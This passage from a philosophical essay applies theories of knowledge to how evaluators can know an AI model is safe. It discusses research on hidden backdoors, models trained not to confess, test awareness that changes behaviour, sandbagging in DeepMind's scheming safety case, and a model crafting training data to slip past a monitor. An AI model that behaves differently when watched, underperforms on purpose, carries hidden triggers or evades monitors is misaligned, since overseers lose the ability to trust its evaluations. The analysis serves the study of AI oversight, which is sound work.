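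Enoch and colleagues also accept limits to their argument. Using someone's record against him can deter him from getting a bad one, and developers have records to protect because they release one model after another. If excluding statistical evidence doesn't improve incentives, or if something else outweighs that benefit, they see no practical reason to exclude it. By the same reasoning, a regulator should be willing to use a base rate if doing so would reduce the number of dangerous models on the market.

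### If the model had been dangerous

An evaluator's belief that her model has no dangerous disposition is sensitive if her tests would have exposed one. If she holds the belief only because models with such dispositions are rare, she would still have held it if her model had one, and she is in the same position as the ticket holder.

Whether her belief can be sensitive depends on how we describe her method. If the method is "inferring from a clean run that the model is safe", it is one-sided like Cindy's, and no test result could give her a sensitive belief that the model is safe. The more natural description is that she runs the tests and believes what they indicate. Tests, like newspapers, can turn out either way, whereas the odds of a lottery are the same whoever wins.

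Nozick's version is better here, for the reason Kattie brings out. Suppose the evaluator runs worthless tests, but her company has an alarm, unknown to her, that would have alerted her at once if anyone had tampered with the model. If the model could have become dangerous only through tampering, her belief that the model is safe would meet the simple version of the condition, although her tests did nothing to support it.

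Claims about failure rates meet the sensitivity condition fairly well. The rule of three sets an upper bound at the rate that would make a run with no failures unlikely. So if the tests resemble real use, an evaluator would most probably have seen a failure had the rate been above the bound, and would not have believed that it was below.

It is harder to have a sensitive belief that the model has no dangerous disposition at all, because it isn't clear how the model would have behaved if it had one. It might have failed often enough for the tests to catch it, very rarely, or only outside the tests, like the three rivals in the earlier calculation.

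Whether the tests would have caught the fault depends on what could have gone wrong with this model. If the main danger was a training mistake that rewarded cheating on all kinds of coding tasks, a model with that fault would probably have cheated often, and ordinary tests would have caught it. But if the main danger was a saboteur who could choose what triggered the fault, he would have chosen something the tests were unlikely to include. To know which danger she faces, an evaluator has to find out how the developer trained the model and who had access to it.

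### Planted faults

An evaluator can estimate the detection rate of her tests by running them on other models in which someone has deliberately hidden a fault, and counting how many of those models she catches. She uses other models because she can't test the dangerous model that her own might have been.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and others obvious, and trained the models not to confess to them. They then gave an AI agent various tools for investigating the models and measured how often it found the hidden behaviour with each tool. The most effective tools used other models to generate a wide range of prompts.

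Success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent found it more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. Better training against confessing made it harder still to find. A set of tools therefore has no single detection rate. Suppose an audit catches 90% of the models trained on documents and 30% of those trained on demonstrations. A collection with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 60%, and a different mixture would give a different figure. An evaluator could use the 60% for her own model only if she had reason to think that its faults, if any, would come from a similar mixture.

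Even a well-measured detection rate doesn't settle whether her belief is sensitive. Suppose her tests catch 90 of 100 planted faults. If each fault had a 90% chance of being caught and the ten misses were bad luck, then her tests would most probably have caught a dangerous fault in her own model too. The tests are then like a newspaper that occasionally misprints a score. But perhaps the ten misses all involved rare triggers, which her tests never catch. If her model's fault would also have had a rare trigger, she would have missed it, and she can't tell from the 90% rate whether it would have had one. Conversely, tests that catch only 10% of planted faults might reliably catch the one kind that her model could realistically have had.

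Evaluators should report which planted faults they missed as well as how many, because ten misses of the same kind are much more worrying than ten with nothing in common. Tests with planted faults are also limited, because researchers have to think of the faults first, and a fault that arises by accident in training may be unlike any of them.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness directly threatens sensitivity. If a dangerous model would have recognised the tests and behaved well as a result, the evaluator would still have believed it was safe.

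Recent system cards suggest that awareness of being tested is common. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. It describes Claude Mythos 5's rate of evaluation awareness as significant and adds that the model does not always mention it. Counting how often a model mentions a test can therefore understate how often it is aware of being in one.

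Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness by examining the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. In the company's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6. Among earlier models, the figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

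We can't tell from these figures whether the awareness made the model behave better, worse or just differently. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this effect. The effect matters a great deal for sensitivity, which depends less on the share of tests a model recognises than on which ones they are and what it does differently in them. Suppose a dangerous model would sabotage code in one out of every 1,000 tests it did not recognise, and in none that it did. If it recognised 43% of the tests at random, a run of 10,000 would still have more than a 99% chance of catching the sabotage, because the model would not recognise about 5,700 of them. But if the tests it recognised were exactly those in which sabotage was possible, the run would have no chance of catching it.

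Some early evidence suggests that the newest models behave differently when told they are being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which its author calls very tentative, compared how often models cheated on a task with and without a statement that the task was part of a test of their behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated much less often with the statement, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. For a model like Fable 5.2, good behaviour in a test that it recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

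The comparison also suggests a check for the problem. If a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance, then its awareness of being tested does not weaken the evidence. Anthropic asks Claude to behave this way in the document that sets out its intended character. But invariance is difficult to test for, because a model might recognise both halves of the comparison as tests.

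### The review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them. DeepMind then gave Gemini tasks that required these abilities, and Gemini did badly.

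In this case a bad score is reassuring, so the belief that Gemini lacks the abilities is sensitive only if Gemini would have scored better with them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined whether the scores could support DeepMind's conclusion. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this for three months. For each result, they asked how much more they would expect it if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. This is close to checking for sensitivity, but it compares probabilities and doesn't require anyone to identify the closest possible world.

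The reviewers found that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness probe the same ability, noticing that a task is impossible without changing a configuration file. The other two each test something different, so there are about three distinct tests. A model that was good at working out its situation in other ways could have failed all nine for the same reason. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and that two others were weak evidence against it.

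Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini does not reliably show the particular behaviours tested, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. Gemini might have failed because it gave up too soon or was bad at using tools. The tests mostly took place in a single session, so they would have missed awareness that builds up over several. Gemini might also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a model that hid these abilities would have got the same low scores. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility, but Barrett and colleagues found no argument that ruled it out.

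The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was unsafe. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had meant it only as research.

Another of their objections would stand even if the tests were perfect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. This required only access to a system for sending out updates and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth. A misaligned model with similar access might need only one harmful change that its reviewers approved. If Gemini would have caused severe harm this way, it could have done so without either of the abilities that DeepMind tested for, and its scores would have been just as reassuring.

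## Safety: whether the belief could easily have been false

To apply the sensitivity condition, an evaluator has to imagine that her model is dangerous, however far-fetched that may be. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard developed a rival, the safety condition, which leaves out far-fetched possibilities. Under this condition, you know something only if your belief, formed by the same method, could not easily have been false. Philosophers call any belief that meets the condition safe, so even the belief that a model is dangerous can be safe.

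A belief is unsafe if there is a close possible world, one that differs only a little from the actual world, in which you use the same method and arrive at the same belief but are wrong. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, you look at a clock at noon, it shows twelve, and you correctly believe that it is noon. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. If you had looked a few minutes later, you would still have believed that it was noon and been wrong, so you don't know that it is noon.

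The three philosophers state the condition differently, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains. Sosa requires that if you were to believe the proposition, it would be true. Williamson requires you to avoid error in every similar case, but doubts that anyone can tell which cases are similar without already having a view about whether you know. Pritchard's more lenient version requires the belief to be true in all very close worlds, but only in most other nearby ones.

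Sosa's version is the contrapositive of the sensitivity condition, but the two are not equivalent, because a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false. In David Lewis's example, if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too, because he might have been delighted to go without her. Sosa's belief that his rubbish will reach the basement is safe, since bags hardly ever snag, but it is not sensitive, because he would still have held it if the bag had snagged. A belief can also be sensitive but unsafe. Suppose Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to give her correct temperature. Her belief is sensitive because, if her temperature had been different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it. It is unsafe because the thermometer could easily have given her a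 wrong reading.

### A few coloured balls

Pritchard uses the safety condition to explain why a ticket holder who reasons only from the odds doesn't know that she lost. Winning was extremely unlikely, but a world in which she won is very like this one, because only a few coloured balls need to fall differently. In that world she would still conclude from the odds that she lost, and she would be wrong. If she reads the result in a newspaper instead, the chance of error may be higher, but Pritchard thinks a world in which she is wrong is less like this one, because a misprint would have to get past the paper's editors.

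He also has an answer to Hawthorne's puzzle about the safari. If the woman has a ticket for tomorrow's draw, a world in which she wins is close, so she knows neither that she won't win nor that she can't afford a safari. If she has no ticket, she knows both, so closure holds in either case. The drawback is that she can lose her knowledge that she can't afford a safari just by buying a ticket on the way home.

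The explanation of the newspaper case is less secure. McEvoy's *Safety, The Lottery Puzzle, and Misprinted Lottery Results* (2009) argues that Pritchard's account fails to solve the puzzle, and Zhao reports McEvoy's point that newspapers do misprint results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a glitch in a typesetting machine may be a smaller change to the world than seven balls landing in different slots. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues more generally that safety accounts struggle to exclude lottery beliefs without also excluding obvious cases of inductive knowledge. For example, we seem to know that Sosa's bag won't snag on its way down the chute, but perhaps it would if just one corner caught on a screw.

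### Marbles and chances

In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) argues that the ordinary idea of safety concerns possibilities rather than probabilities, so closeness can't be a matter of probability. If someone shot you, you were not safe from being shot. And if you are safe from being shot by X, by Y and by anybody else, you are safe from being shot. Both inferences work if "safe" means that you are not shot in any close world. Neither works if it means that the risk is small, since unlikely things happen and small risks add up. This view lets Williamson keep multi-premise closure, which Hill and Schechter gave up because risks accumulate.

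But safety can't easily do without chance altogether. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, start from the fact that, on a natural reading of quantum mechanics, a marble you drop has a tiny chance of passing straight through the floor. If everything with some chance of happening were close, you would not know that the marble will land on the floor, or almost anything else about the future. So a safety theorist has to say that some outcomes are remote even though they have a chance of happening. It is much harder to say this of outcomes with a high chance. If a washing machine will probably break down, surely it could easily break down. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio show that this modest link between chance and closeness is enough to cause trouble:

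1. A vast number of people each drop a marble, and each believes that their own marble will land on the floor.
2. If there are enough marbles, there is a high chance that at least one will pass through.
3. So there is a close world in which at least one does.
4. In that world its owner has a false belief, so her actual belief is unsafe.
5. Everyone has the same grounds, so it would be arbitrary to say that she alone lacks knowledge.

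Either nobody knows where their marble will land, or what you know about your marble depends on how many strangers are also dropping marbles. Giving up multi-premise closure doesn't avoid this choice, because nobody in the example combines beliefs.

Quantum chances are so small that no realistic number of marbles would make an escape likely, but the argument also works with larger chances. For example, 1,000 developers might each correctly believe, after a clean run, that their own model is harmless. If each had a 1 in 200 chance of producing a dangerous model that would pass the tests, it was more than 99% likely that at least one would do so. It would be odd if having fewer competitors let a developer know more about her own model.

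Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider three responses open to a safety theorist. She could allow that people can know things that are false in a few close worlds, but then ticket holders can often know that they lost, and multi-premise closure fails. She could deny that high-chance events are always close, but this breaks the connection with danger that made the condition attractive. Or she could judge closeness separately for each belief. Multi-premise closure would probably fail on this option too, but Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio take it seriously, and it seems the best of the three because a stranger's marble then has no bearing on yours.

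Williamson is more willing to separate knowledge from chance, and accepts that in extreme cases people know things that were objectively improbable. He also suggests that a world may not be close because something in it goes against a trend in the actual world, even if no law of nature forbids it. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, he points out that the difficulty affects all but the most extreme theories of knowledge, so it gives no special reason to reject safety.

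### The eaten ticket and the missing prize

Some lottery beliefs seem to be safe without being knowledge. Zhao discusses a case from the philosopher Broncano-Berrocal in which Lisa buys a lottery ticket for her twin sister Lottie and puts it in a drawer. Lottie hears about it and believes she won't win because the odds are so low. Her number then comes up, but weeks earlier someone cleaning the drawer had dropped the ticket on the floor, and the dog ate it. Lottie is right that she won't win, but plainly only by luck. Yet if the dog was bound to eat the ticket, there is no close world in which she is wrong, so her belief is safe.

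Safety theorists can answer with a globalised condition, which requires that the method could not easily have produced a false belief in this proposition or a relevantly similar one. They need a condition like this for mathematics anyway. If you toss a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and it lands in favour of the multiplication, your belief could not have been false. But you don't know it, because the coin could just as easily have landed in favour of the division, which is wrong. Lottie's reasoning could easily have led her to the false belief that the numbers on her ticket were not the winning ones, so the globalised condition correctly implies that she doesn't know she won't win.

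Zhao devised a case meant to avoid this reply. Jimmy buys one of 100,000 lottery tickets and believes, because of the odds, that he won't win. Unknown to the players, the company has run out of money and plans to announce that an unsold ticket has won. Jimmy could win only if the company recovered financially, dropped its plan and then drew his number. No world in which all that happens seems close, so his belief is safe. But he knows no more about his ticket than a player in an honest lottery does.

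The globalised condition doesn't obviously help, because "my numbers won't be the winning ones" is just as secure. Jimmy does falsely believe that he has a 1 in 100,000 chance, but Zhao replies that this belief is one of his premises, not something his method produces. Safety theorists could require that the method involve no false beliefs, but this would rule out too many cases of knowledge. Someone whose watch is a minute slow can know that it is past two o'clock, even if she infers this from the false belief that it is exactly 2:30.

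One could say that safety is only one requirement for knowledge and that Jimmy fails another. Zhao finds it puzzling that two players with the same evidence and the same reasoning should fail for different reasons. Also, if the company had chosen its trick by a single vote, the draw could easily have been honest, and Jimmy's belief would have been unsafe. Yet nobody would think that the size of the majority affects how good his grounds for the belief are.

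### A lottery that takes five thousand years

Jimmy's case depends on a dishonest company, but *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination* (Ochoa 2025) describes a fair lottery whose result could not easily have been different. A federation of planets holds a draw every 5,000 years, and each planet selects one digit of an extremely long winning number through some enormous process. On one planet, fungus spreads over platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a patch happens to look like a digit. Annie believes from the odds that her ticket lost, and she is right. Her number differs from the winning number in every digit, so she would have won only if every planet had produced a different result. A world in which she won is therefore very unlike the actual one, but she still doesn't seem to know that she lost.

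A safety theorist might set the limit on closeness wide enough to include Annie's win, but Ochoa argues that this would rule out ordinary knowledge too. Annie knows that her ticket is next to a box in a secret drawer. Her boyfriend could have found the drawer and swapped the ticket for a copy, and a world in which he did so is much more like the actual one than a world in which she won. Any limit that includes the win therefore includes the swap, which would mean that she doesn't know where her ticket is.

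Under the globalised condition, Annie's belief is unsafe if she could easily have held the winning ticket. Ochoa removes that possibility by changing the story so that an algorithm assigned the numbers to families long ago on the basis of their genes, and people inherit them. Ochoa concludes that either a luckily true belief is not the same as an unsafe one, or something other than luck stops lottery beliefs from being knowledge.

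The example depends on how we measure closeness between worlds. Ochoa compares whole worlds, including 5,000 years of fungal growth. But a few spores landing elsewhere at the start might have changed a planet's digit. If we count only the changes needed to set a different result in motion, Annie's win is closer than it is on Ochoa's measure, though it still needs a change on every planet. The two measures agree for an ordinary draw, where a small change produces a small difference, but they can disagree for the training of an AI model.

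### What could have been different about a model

Before training starts, a computer fills a model with random numbers generated from a single number called the seed. Picking a different seed is about as small a change as a developer could make, but it would change nearly every number in the finished model.

A fixed seed and fixed data may allow only one training outcome, but that doesn't show that the belief couldn't easily have been false. Williamson points out that a ball balanced on the tip of a cone is not safe from falling, even in a deterministic world, because its starting position could easily have been slightly different. Nor does it matter that training is over. Someone who looks at red shoes under red lights doesn't know that the shoes are red if the shop could easily have put out white ones, even though it arranged the display before she arrived.

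Suppose an evaluator correctly believes, after her model passes its tests, that it has no dangerous disposition. Her belief is unsafe if training could easily have produced a dangerous model that would have passed the same tests. If the tests would have caught any dangerous disposition that could easily have arisen, her belief is safe even if training often goes wrong, because when it does, she doesn't believe that the model is harmless. Her belief is also safe, however bad the tests are, if training could not easily have gone wrong.

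That second route to safety is troubling because it puts the evaluator in Jimmy's position. If her tests were worthless but her model came from an unusually reliable training team, her belief that the model is harmless would be safe, but she would not know it is harmless if she knew nothing about the team. The globalised condition may exclude her case, since the same tests would have led her to a false belief about a dangerous model from elsewhere, but only if she could easily have been testing such a model.

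If the model has no dangerous disposition, testing it with different prompts would not give it one, so a different sample could not have made her belief false. The prompts and the model's random choices do matter to the claim that its next output will be harmless, because a rare random failure, like a lottery win, would require only a slightly different draw.

Whether a belief about a particular deployment is safe depends partly on the conditions of use. A company may correctly believe that its model will not sabotage code next month, but the belief may be true only because no file the company uses contains the string that triggers sabotage. If an employee could easily download such a file, the belief is unsafe. A belief about deployment is more secure when it rests on a true claim about the model's dispositions, such as that it has no such trigger, because then downloading the file would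 make no difference.

### How easily training goes wrong

Small changes in training data can have large effects. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In emergent misalignment, examples of a narrow kind of bad behaviour make the fine-tuned model behave badly in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes models that became misaligned after training on code with security flaws. Training on secure code had no such effect. Researchers also found basically no misalignment when they kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason.

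Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and also by training a single rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on to a model. They report that experts surveyed before the discovery was published found it highly unexpected. A developer's sense of what could easily go wrong is therefore a poor guide to which worlds are close.

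The size of the effect varies. A sceptical commenter on the LessWrong post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that attempts with one model, Qwen-2.5-32B, gave misaligned answers only 4% to 6% of the time, and argues that the more dramatic results depended on hand-picked questions. But the possibility of a 5% rate poses little threat to an evaluator's knowledge that a model is safe, because a model that gave misaligned answers that often would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 similar questions without giving one.

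These experiments compare different data and different models, so they don't show how often two runs that differ only in their seed would produce one harmless model and one dangerous one. Some indirect evidence suggests that seeds matter less than data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that different fine-tunes converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment, and argued that this broad solution is more stable than a narrow one. If so, data that misalign a model in one run will probably do so in another, and a developer with good data is less likely to get a dangerous model because of an unlucky seed.

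Developers screen their data for this reason, but screening can fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

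This doesn't show that such data could easily have slipped into an ordinary training run. The game was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences. A capable model had to search for examples that worked, which suggests that they are uncommon. But a saboteur with access to the training data and a similar monitor to practise against would search for them deliberately. Whether the world in which the saboteur succeeds is close depends on whether such a person exists, and we may be unable to tell that from the finished model or its test results.

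*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) shows that an innocent decision to add clean training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Clarke and colleagues told a "teacher" model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A "student" model trained on a few thousand of these sequences still answered in English. But when they mixed the same sequences with clean ones, which the teacher had produced for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael, and in English otherwise.

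Answering in German is harmless, but the same pattern with a harmful behaviour would give a clear case of an unsafe belief. A developer who had unknowingly trained only on the poisoned sequences would be right that her model had no backdoor. If she had also added some ordinary data, as developers often do, the model would have had a backdoor, and tests that never mentioned Michael would have missed it. Adding ordinary data would have been harmless for a developer with no poisoned data. A developer may be unable to tell whether her data is poisoned, and so whether her belief is safe.

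### Would it have been the same model?

All this assumes that her model could have turned out differently. One might object that a different training run would have produced a different model, and that her belief is about the model she has.

There is a good case for the objection. A finished model is a particular set of numbers, and copies of it count as the same model because they share those numbers. If a company trained twice with different seeds and kept both results, it would have two models and could delete one without affecting the other. So when we imagine training with another seed, we seem to be imagining a different model in the original's place. On this view, a model with no dangerous disposition has none in any close world, because its numbers determine how it would behave in any given situation.

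On the other side, developers plan, name and announce a model before they know any of its final weights. They say that it might have turned out worse, and they keep using the name after they retrain it. This way of speaking makes most sense for fine-tuning, where two runs that start from the same partly trained model and use different examples look like two ways of developing the same model. It makes less sense for training from scratch, where two runs with different seeds may have nothing in common but the plan.

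If knowledge required only the simple safety condition, this dispute would matter a great deal. Anyone who happened to believe "this set of numbers is harmless", and was right, would have a safe belief however careless her method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with a barn. Jones drives through an area full of fake barns, looks at a real one and thinks, "That is a barn." That object could not have been anything but a barn, but he could easily have looked at a fake and thought the same, so he doesn't seem to know. The globalised condition explains why, because it also counts the mistake he could easily have made about a fake.

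It also makes it much less important whether a model trained with another seed would count as the same model. If another seed would have given the evaluator a dangerous model that passed her tests, she would have formed a false belief by the same method in either case. It matters more which other beliefs count as similar to hers. Some safety theorists include all beliefs that belong to the same inquiry. If she is asking whether the model her company is about to release is harmless, these include beliefs about models the company might have trained with another seed or a slightly different mix of data, but probably not beliefs about a rival company's models.

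A developer could investigate this by training, say, 50 small versions of a model with different seeds and data mixes, and looking for any that are dangerous but pass the tests. To recognise them, she would need a better way of finding faults than those tests. If she found none, the rate of such models could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. If she found one, her belief about the released model would probably be unsafe by Williamson's strict condition, because a slightly different run could have misled her. It might still be safe by Pritchard's condition, if the bad run differed enough from the real one to fall outside the very close worlds. To tell whether it did, she would have to find out what had changed in that run and how close the same thing had come to happening in the run that produced her model.

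## Normic support: whether error would need explaining

If one of 50 training runs produced a dangerous model, the developer would ask what had gone wrong in that run, but nobody asks what went wrong when a ticket wins the lottery. The philosopher Martin Smith bases a theory of justified belief on this difference. On his theory, even a belief that is almost certain to be true is unjustified if it could turn out false without something unusual to explain the mistake.

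### The computer in the next room

Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be*, imagines that a random number sets his computer's background colour whenever he turns it on. One of the million possible numbers makes the background red, and the other 999,999 make it blue. He turns the computer on and goes into the next room without looking at the screen. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random numbers, then enters the room with the computer, sees a blue background and believes that it is blue.

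On Smith's evidence, it is 99.9999% likely that the background is blue. On Bruce's evidence it is presumably less likely, because people sometimes hallucinate or misjudge colours in strange lighting. Yet Bruce can simply say that the background is blue, while Smith should say only that it almost certainly is. If the power failed before Smith could look, Smith, unlike Bruce, might think that he would never know what colour the background had been.

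Smith explains the contrast by asking what would have to be true if each of them were wrong. If the background looked blue to Bruce but was really red, there would have to be some reason, such as a hallucination or a coloured light shining on the screen. But if the computer had picked the one red number, there would be nothing special to explain, because that number was as likely to come up as any other. Evidence *normically supports* a proposition when it would take more explanation for the proposition to be false despite the evidence than for it to be true. Bruce therefore has normic support for his belief about the background, but Smith does not have it for his.

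Normic support depends on what is normal in the sense of needing no explanation, which can differ from what is frequent. Suppose roadworks make Tim late home every day for a month. It can still be true that he would normally be home by six, because the roadworks explain each late arrival, while an arrival by six would need no explanation.

To make the idea precise, Smith ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. Evidence E normically supports a proposition P if and only if

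every world where E holds and P does not ranks below the most normal worlds where both hold.

In the most normal worlds where the background looks blue to Bruce, it is blue. Worlds where he is hallucinating are less normal. For Smith, worlds where the computer picks the red number are just as normal as worlds where it picks a blue one. Choosing from a trillion numbers instead of a million would make red less likely without making it less normal.

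### A candidate for knowledge

Smith is describing justified belief rather than knowledge. He thinks a belief is justified when the believer has done her part, so that only something outside her control could keep her from knowing. Someone who sees a red wall under a hidden red lamp has done her part, but the ticket holder has not. Since Smith requires normic support for justification, the ticket holder's belief that she lost is unjustified and so not a candidate for knowledge. She should believe only that she has very probably lost.

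This is a stronger claim than the sensitivity and safety theorists make, and most people seem to reject it. Large majorities called the ticket holder's belief justified, both in Turri and Friedman's survey and in the one Smith ran with Ebert and Durbach. Respondents may have meant only that the belief was reasonable, while Smith uses "justified" for whatever makes a belief a candidate for knowledge. Still, the surveys fit his claims about knowledge much better than those about justification.

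His theory does explain why it can be reasonable to act on a false belief, which the sensitivity condition cannot. Suppose Bob has the winning ticket in a local lottery with 100 tickets, but the television announcer hallucinates and reads out a different number. It is reasonable for Bob to throw his ticket away, though it would not be if he had only heard that the odds were a million to one against him. His belief that he lost can't be sensitive, because it is false and he holds it anyway. But he has normic support for it, since his mistake could not have happened without something like the hallucination.

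The theory also gives the right answer about Zhao's rigged lottery, in which Jimmy could not easily have won because the company planned to announce an unsold ticket. Jimmy doesn't know about the plan and has only the odds to go on, so, like any other player, he lacks normic support.

The rigged lottery is harder for theories on which a belief is knowledge only if it is true in all normal circumstances. Given the company's plan, it would be very abnormal for Jimmy to win, so his belief seems to meet this condition. A defender could reply that the plan is abnormal, and that in the most normal worlds the draw is honest and Jimmy might win. But the hidden red lamp is abnormal too, and if we ignore it, the belief about the wall meets the condition and wrongly counts as knowledge. So the defender has to count the lamp and ignore the plan, or add a further condition. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*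 argues more generally that the lottery problem threatens safety conditions based on normality as well as those based on closeness. Smith avoids the difficulty by making normic support a condition on justification only, which leaves open what else knowledge requires.

### Fifty dinner guests

Hill and Schechter gave up multi-premise closure because small risks add up when a person combines beliefs. Normic support does not weaken in this way. Smith, in *Civil Liability and the 50%+ Standard of Proof*, gives a short argument:

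1. Suppose your evidence normically supports P and also normically supports Q.
2. Then if P is false, something needs explaining, and the same goes for Q.
3. "P and Q" can be false only if P is false or Q is false.
4. So if "P and Q" is false, something needs explaining, which means that your evidence normically supports "P and Q".

The most normal worlds where "P and Q" is false are either the most normal worlds where P is false or the most normal worlds where Q is false, whichever are more normal. "P and Q" therefore has exactly as much support as P or Q, whichever has less.

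This gives Smith a solution to Kyburg's paradox. Because nobody is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose, there is no need to conclude that they all will.

Strangely, a person can also have normic support for a claim that is very unlikely to be true. Suppose 50 people have accepted a dinner invitation, and each is 90% likely to come. If one stays away, there will be a reason, such as a cold or a car accident. The host therefore has normic support for believing that each guest will come, and so that all 50 will. But if the guests' chances are independent, the probability that they all come is only about 1 in 200.

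Smith considers two responses. On a hybrid view, a justified belief needs both normic support and a high enough probability, and multi-premise closure fails. On a more radical view, closure holds and the host can be justified in believing something that is very unlikely. In his later book, Smith says the more radical view may be correct in the end.

Anyone responsible for AI systems should prefer the hybrid view. Suppose a company relies on 500 independent safeguards. Each has a 99% chance of lasting the year and would fail only if something identifiable went wrong. The company has normic support for believing that all 500 will last, but the probability that they will is less than 1%.

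Multi-premise closure is also a problem for Smith's answer to Hawthorne. Smith says we can be justified in believing that a healthy person won't soon have a fatal heart attack, because a sudden death would need explaining in a way that a lottery win would not. But suppose you know that at least one of a million healthy people will die of a heart attack this month. If your evidence normically supported each person's survival, it would normically support the survival of all of them, which you know to be false. So it doesn't support at least one person's survival, and if you have the same evidence about everyone, it supports nobody's.

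DeRose's imaginary newspaper raises the same problem. If readers know that one copy of each edition reverses every score, a reader with that copy would be wrong without anything unusual having happened. Smith would have to say that none of the readers is justified in believing that the Bulls won, which most people would find hard to accept. The saboteur's lottery of 1,000 models works the same way. Tampering with a model is abnormal, but an evaluator who knows that exactly one was tampered with, and has the same evidence about each, has no normic support for believing that model 1 is harmless.

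### Gatecrashers in court

The philosophical debate about normic support has largely been about law. Blome-Tillmann's *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* discusses a case like Joe's at the concert. At a rodeo, 1,000 people sat in the stands but only 300 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can prove that they paid. The organisers sue John, who appears in a photograph of the crowd. In a civil case the plaintiff is supposed to win if the claim is more likely than not, and it is 70% likely that John got in without paying. But courts consistently reject such cases. If they didn't, the organisers could win against everyone in the photograph, including those who had paid.

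A police officer's testimony that she saw John climb the fence would be enough for the court, even if it made his guilt no more than 70% likely. Smith's theory explains the difference between this testimony and the attendance figures. If John paid, the officer's testimony needs an explanation, such as that she lied or mistook him for somebody else. But if the only evidence is the attendance figures, he may just happen to be one of the 300 who paid.

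In *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Smith applies the same idea to the rule that a jury may convict only if it has no reasonable doubt. Suppose security guards find unpaid goods in a shopper's bag. A juror who doubts that he stole them needs some story about how they got there. Smith calls this an active doubt. Now suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and prosecutors pick one of the 100 at random and charge him. A juror can doubt his guilt without any story, because he may be the one who took no part. Smith calls this a passive doubt, and he thinks passive doubts are always reasonable.

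Normic support can even favour the less likely side. Suppose 95% of the buses in a town belong to the Blue Bus company and 5% to Red Bus, and a witness says that a Red Bus vehicle damaged someone's property. Smith supposes that such a witness would correctly identify a Red Bus vehicle 76% of the time, and would mistake a Blue Bus vehicle for one 8% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the bus belonged to Blue Bus are

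(0.08/0.76) × (0.95/0.05) = 2

or two to one. But if the witness is wrong, something must explain her mistake, so the evidence normically supports the claim that the bus belonged to Red Bus. Smith concludes that the court should find against Red Bus. His main argument is about fairness. If a plaintiff can't win by citing Blue Bus's share of the buses, Red Bus shouldn't be able to escape liability by citing it.

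The same reasoning would be dangerous if a regulator used it to approve AI models. Suppose 95% of models of a certain type are dangerous, and an inspector as reliable as the witness reports that one of them is harmless. Her report has only a one in three chance of being right, and no sensible regulator would release the model, even though an error in her report would need explaining. Smith's argument depends on treating the two sides of a civil case equally, but a regulator has no similar duty to treat releasing a dangerous model and holding back a harmless one as equally bad mistakes.

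### The bark beetle and the bullfight

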